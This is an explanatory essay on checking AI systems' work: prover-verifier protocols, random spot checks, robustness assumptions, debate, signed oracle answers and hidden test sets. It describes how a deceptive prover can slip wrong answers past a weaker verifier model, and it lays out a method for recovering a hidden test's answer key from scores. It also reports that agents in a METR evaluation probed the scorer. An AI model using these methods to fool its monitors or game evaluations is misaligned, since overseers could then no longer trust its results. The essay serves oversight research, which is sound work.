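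Running the verifier again on the same wrong answer with new coins can tell the two failures apart. Better or more frequent random questions can help if the verifier now usually rejects, but not if it keeps accepting. Hammond and Adam-Day ran their trained systems ten times on each test program and counted how often the verifier was wrong in all ten runs. Most of their protocols did much better on this measure than a verifier working alone. Ten failures in a row suggest a fault in the verifier's judgement, though they don't prove that it would fail on every draw.

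Zhang and colleagues directly tested whether the verifier would accept wrong answers, again with Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5. They instructed the prover to defend a wrong answer to each of 198 science questions, and Haiku accepted 12 of these answers (6.1%). When the prover was also instructed to keep up a convincing defence and knew that the verifier was a smaller model, Haiku accepted 18 (9.1%). The difference could be due to chance. They ran each question only once per condition, so the test cannot show whether Haiku accepted a wrong answer through bad luck or bad judgement.

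The same pair gave a clearer sign of poor judgement on the harder questions of Humanity's Last Exam, where Haiku accepted 32.1% of Sonnet's false initial answers unchanged but only 25.0% of the true ones, although Sonnet had not been told to deceive. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the verifier may have lacked the knowledge or tools to check difficult claims. Their own protocol would allow a model as the checker only if its chance of passing a false claim had a known upper bound for every prover strategy.

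## Random checks of an AI system's work

Checking an AI system's work often takes more than software. A lawyer has to judge whether a contract clause is sound, and a laboratory test has to show whether a molecule binds to its target. A verifier usually can't afford to repeat every judgment or test, but it can repeat a random sample.

### How many checks it takes

Suppose an AI system divides its work into steps, a fraction δ of the steps are wrong, and a check always exposes a wrong step. A check of a randomly chosen step finds no error with probability 1 − δ, so k independent checks all find no error with probability (1 − δ)^k. If 1% of the steps are wrong, 300 checks all find no error with probability 0.99^300, or about 5%. If errors are rarer, it takes proportionally more checks to reach the same 5%, about 3/δ. For a given δ, the same number of checks works equally well whether there are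 ten thousand steps or a billion.

If 300 random checks find no errors, that is good evidence that fewer than 1% of the steps are wrong, but hardly any evidence that all of them are right. If exactly one of a million steps is wrong, 300 checks have a 0.03% chance of finding it. To have a 95% chance, the verifier would have to check 950,000 different steps.

The formula also assumes a perfect reviewer. If the reviewer recognises a wrong step only half the time, 300 checks at δ = 1% miss everything with probability 0.995^300, or about 22%. The probability is higher still if the prover can predict which kinds of error the reviewer overlooks, because it can then make only those.

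Predictable checks may catch nothing, because the prover can do the checked steps correctly and falsify the rest. As with a language model's questions, the verifier should therefore use outside randomness to choose which steps to check, after the prover has committed to every step.

### Why one wrong answer can stay hidden

A verifier can do much better than sampling steps when it checks an ordinary computation. In sumcheck and the GKR protocol, it evaluates polynomials at random points, which probably exposes even a single wrong number.

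This technique fails when the computation consults a person, an experiment or the web. Complexity theorists call such a source an oracle because the verifier can ask it questions but can't see how it arrives at the answers. The random oracle that stands in for a hash function is a special case. The failure occurs because sumcheck would need the oracle's value at points that don't correspond to any real question. For example, a lawyer can say whether clause 12 of a contract is sound, but has no answer for a point that matches no clause.

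In 2025, Annalisa Barbara, Alessandro Chiesa and Ziyi Guan proved that no other technique can fill this gap in general. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) describes the result as showing that no interactive argument can give every computation with an oracle a verifier much faster than the computation itself. The proof uses a random oracle, whose answers are independent, so knowing some reveals nothing about the others. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) gives the intuition that if the output depends on every answer being correct, the verifier has to check every answer.

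A simple example shows why interaction doesn't help. A prover claims that an odd number of the oracle's answers to a million yes-or-no questions are "yes". Suppose there were a protocol in which an honest prover always convinced the verifier of a true claim. If the real number is even, a cheater could proceed as follows:

1. It picks one of the million questions at random and pretends that the oracle gave the opposite answer.
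2. With this change the number of yeses is odd, so the cheater runs the honest prover's program on the altered answers.
3. The verifier asks the real oracle some questions of its own. Unless it asks the altered one, everything it sees matches an honest run with a true claim, so it accepts.

The verifier can't tell from the run which question the cheater altered. To reject the false claim with probability 99%, it must ask, on average, at least 990,000 of the million questions itself. Keeping its coins secret or adding rounds does not reduce this number. Limiting provers to feasible computations doesn't help either, because the cheater needs hardly more computing power than the honest prover.

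The theorem rules out a fast method that works for every computation and every oracle, but fast methods could still exist that make further assumptions about the computation or the oracle.

### Computations that tolerate some wrong answers

Chen, Kalai and Xi assume that the computation is ε-robust, meaning that its output stays the same whenever at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers change. The odd-or-even example is not robust, because one changed answer reverses the output. A majority vote over 10,000 judgments is 1%-robust if the number in favor is always more than 100 away from 5,000.

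In some computations, later questions depend on earlier answers, so one false answer can change the questions that follow. The definition counts only the falsified answers. It allows the later questions to differ, as long as the computation would produce them given the earlier answers.

Robustness makes sampling useful again. If more than a fraction ε of the answers are false, a moderate number of random checks will probably find one, and if fewer are false, the output is still right. The simplest protocol that Chen and colleagues give is an interactive argument:

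1. The prover runs the whole computation, records every question and answer, and commits to the record with a Merkle tree.
2. It gives a short proof that the committed record makes the computation accept, and that the computation would ask exactly the recorded questions.
3. The verifier draws 2/ε positions at random, and the prover opens the record at those positions.
4. The verifier puts those questions to the oracle and compares the answers.

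For ε = 1%, the verifier asks 200 questions, whether the computation involved ten thousand or a billion. If more than 1% of the recorded answers are false, the probability that all 200 checks miss the false answers is at most 0.99^200, or about 13%. With 600 questions, this bound falls to about 0.24%. The prover might also cheat by breaking the hash function or the short proof, but this should be infeasible.

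### Checksums against unlimited provers

A prover with unlimited computing power could open a Merkle tree in more than one way. For this case, Chen and colleagues have the prover first send checksums, which are shorter summaries of its record. Many records have the same checksum, but at most one of them can be close to any fixed record.

In a small example, the checksum of a list is two numbers modulo 97, the sum of its entries and the sum of each entry times its position. For the list (3, 8, 5), these are 16 and 3 + 16 + 15 = 34. Changing the 8 to 9 or the 5 to 6 makes the first number 17 either way, but the second becomes 36 in one case and 37 in the other. For lists of up to 97 entries, any two different lists that each differ from the original in at most one entry have different checksums. The checksums in the paper do the same for many more changes.

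The verifier then uses an interactive proof of proximity, a protocol in which it reads only a few positions of a long record and rejects any record that is far from every acceptable one. It chooses the positions only at the end of the protocol. The prover then sends the questions and answers recorded at those positions, and the verifier asks the oracle those questions.

The verifier must also check that these were the right questions. If they depend on earlier answers, it runs another proof of proximity on the part of the record that contains those answers, and works backwards until it reaches questions that depend only on the original input. The checksums limit the prover to one version of the earlier answers. Without them, it could wait to see which positions the verifier asked for and then choose among several slightly false versions.

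The number of questions depends on the assumptions. In the following table, d is the number of levels of questions, where each level may depend on answers from earlier levels. For unlimited provers, the soundness error is 2^(−σ), and the counts omit constant and logarithmic factors.

| Assumption | Provers covered | Questions to the oracle |
|---|---|---|
| ε-robust, all questions depend only on the input | Unlimited | σ/ε |
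| ε-robust, d levels of questions | Unlimited | σ·d/ε |
| ε-robust, any number of levels | Bounded | 2/ε, for an error below 1/2 |
| The oracle is a low-degree polynomial | Bounded | 1 |

Protection against unlimited provers also requires more communication. The checksums have to allow for changes to a fraction ε of the record, so for a million questions and ε = 1%, they must contain at least tens of thousands of numbers. Software can read these, so the human expert only has to handle the sampled questions.

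In the last row of the table, the computation doesn't need to be robust. The prover commits to a polynomial G that encodes the questions and a polynomial F that encodes the answers. The verifier picks a random point u, asks the oracle the question G(u), and compares the answer with F(u). One false answer among a million changes F at almost every point, so a single question will probably reveal it. But G(u) is usually not a question a person could answer. Chen and colleagues suggest databases as a possible use, since any table of data can be extended to a polynomial. However, the polynomial's value at a random point generally depends on every entry, so someone the verifier trusts would have to compute it.

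### Making human judgments robust

Chen and colleagues consider robustness a natural assumption for human judgment, because people make mistakes and an output that depends on a handful of their answers doesn't mean much. To make a task more robust, they suggest rephrasing each question or asking several people, then taking the majority answer.

Repetition alone does not help much when one item can decide the outcome. Suppose a contract passes only if all 1,000 clauses are sound, and five lawyers judge each clause by majority vote. Five opinions protect well against scattered mistakes, but a cheating prover can get one bad clause approved by falsifying three of the five opinions on it. The result therefore tolerates only two false answers out of 5,000, so ε is 0.04%, and the protocol for bounded provers would need 2/0.0004 = 5,000 questions, as many as asking every lawyer about every clause.

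The final decision has to tolerate errors, for example by passing a document even if a few clauses need work. That may suit training, where occasional bad labels do limited harm, better than reviewing a contract in which one bad clause could ruin the client. Chen and colleagues haven't tested their protocols on real tasks, and they leave open which tasks are robust enough and how to describe the effect of redundancy precisely.

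### Debate and signed answers

Debate relies on an honest opponent, instead of robustness, to expose errors. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed having two AI systems argue before a human judge. In the odd-or-even example, an honest opponent could point to the altered answer, and the judge would need to ask only that question. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes a protocol that needs only a constant number of human judgments, however long the computation. But the honest side must find the false step, and *Debate update* warns that a dishonest debater can often construct arguments that make this very hard. A protocol discussed in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) assumes that small changes in its starting probabilities do not affect the computation much. If they do, the protocol gives no answer rather than a false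 one.

Chiesa and colleagues instead have the oracle sign each question together with its answer. The prover collects the signed answers and gives a short proof that they are genuine and make the computation accept. The verifier doesn't query the oracle, and the computation needn't be robust, since even one false answer would require a forged signature. The proof can also keep the data confidential, which Chiesa and colleagues show is impossible in general without some such addition. The verifier has to trust the signer, such as a doctor or a laboratory, to sign only genuine answers and protect the signing key. The security proof treats the oracle as a fixed function. If a doctor might answer the same question differently the next day, a prover could ask repeatedly and use only the most favorable answer, unless the signer keeps a log.

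### Hidden tests

Many evaluations of AI systems use questions that the developer has not seen. To test the claim that a model does well on a certain kind of task, the evaluator marks its answers to a random sample of such tasks. If the model would fail 1% of them, 300 hidden questions have a 95% chance of including at least one that it fails, by the same formula as before.

Keeping the questions secret keeps the sample representative. If they leak, the developer can train the model on their answers, and a high score is then weak evidence of how well the model does other tasks. The evaluator can safely publish its method for writing questions and the range of topics, as long as there are too many possible questions to memorise.

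Even if the questions stay secret, scores gradually reveal the answers, just as repeated verdicts can reveal a verifier's reused coins. Suppose a test has 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and the evaluator reports how many answers are right. The developer can learn the whole answer key in 1,001 submissions by changing one answer at a time and seeing whether the score goes up or down.

A rougher method needs fewer submissions. The developer submits 400 sheets of random guesses, which typically score about 13 points above or below 500. It reverses every answer on the sheets that scored below 500, then takes the majority answer to each question. This gets about 69% of the questions right without anyone reading them. Rounding scores to a whole percentage doesn't prevent this, because about three-quarters of the random sheets' scores still round to something other than 50%.

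Repeated testing can also mislead an honest developer. If 100 models each have a true accuracy of 80% and make independent errors, the best score on a 1,000-question test will be about 83% on average. A developer that reports this score as the model's accuracy will overstate it by about three percentage points.

In 2015, Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed a reusable version of the holdout set, the data that researchers keep back for testing. Their method compares a model's score on the hidden data with its score on the training data. If the two are close, it returns only the training score, which the developer could have computed anyway. If they differ by more than a slightly randomised threshold, it returns the score on the hidden data with random noise added. Each answer then depends very little on any one hidden item, a property borrowed from differential privacy. The evaluator can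 answer many more queries this way, but must stop after a set number of large differences, because each of those answers weakens the protection.

Fresh questions avoid the problem altogether. They take little work to produce when a program can generate a problem and check the answer, as with products of random matrices. The program can be public, as long as the evaluator draws new random bits after the developer has fixed the model. Experts need more time to write questions. A pool of 10,000 is enough for 20 evaluations of 500 questions each without repeats. For a rare disease with only a few hundred recorded cases, the evaluator may have to reuse them.

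Hiding the questions does not protect a faulty scoring program. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, the evaluation organization METR found in August 2026 that AI agents in a July evaluation seemed mainly motivated by learning how the scorer worked. A sound scorer would remain sound even if the agents learned how it worked, but new random questions can't fix one that always accepts certain wrong answers.

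### Which claims can be sampled

Random checks suit claims that someone can divide into parts and mark right or wrong one at a time. For example, if an AI system claims to have applied a given checklist to all 10,000 clauses of a set of contracts, a lawyer can apply the checklist to a random sample of clauses and compare the results. The protocols of Chen and colleagues likewise require the verifier to have a description of the computation, even if it lacks the resources to run it. They don't show how to check a task that nobody knows how to describe, so they can't check a claim that a contract is the best possible one until someone states how to decide that.

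A claim about what an AI system wants has no obvious parts to sample. To test whether a model wants to be honest, an evaluator first has to define honesty by something observable, such as how often, in customer-service conversations, the model contradicts the records it has been given. If 3,000 random conversations contain no contradiction, that is good evidence that the rate in such conversations is below one in 1,000. But the model could avoid contradictions because it wants to be honest or because its developer trained it to repeat the records, and sampling more conversations of the same kind would not distinguish the two.
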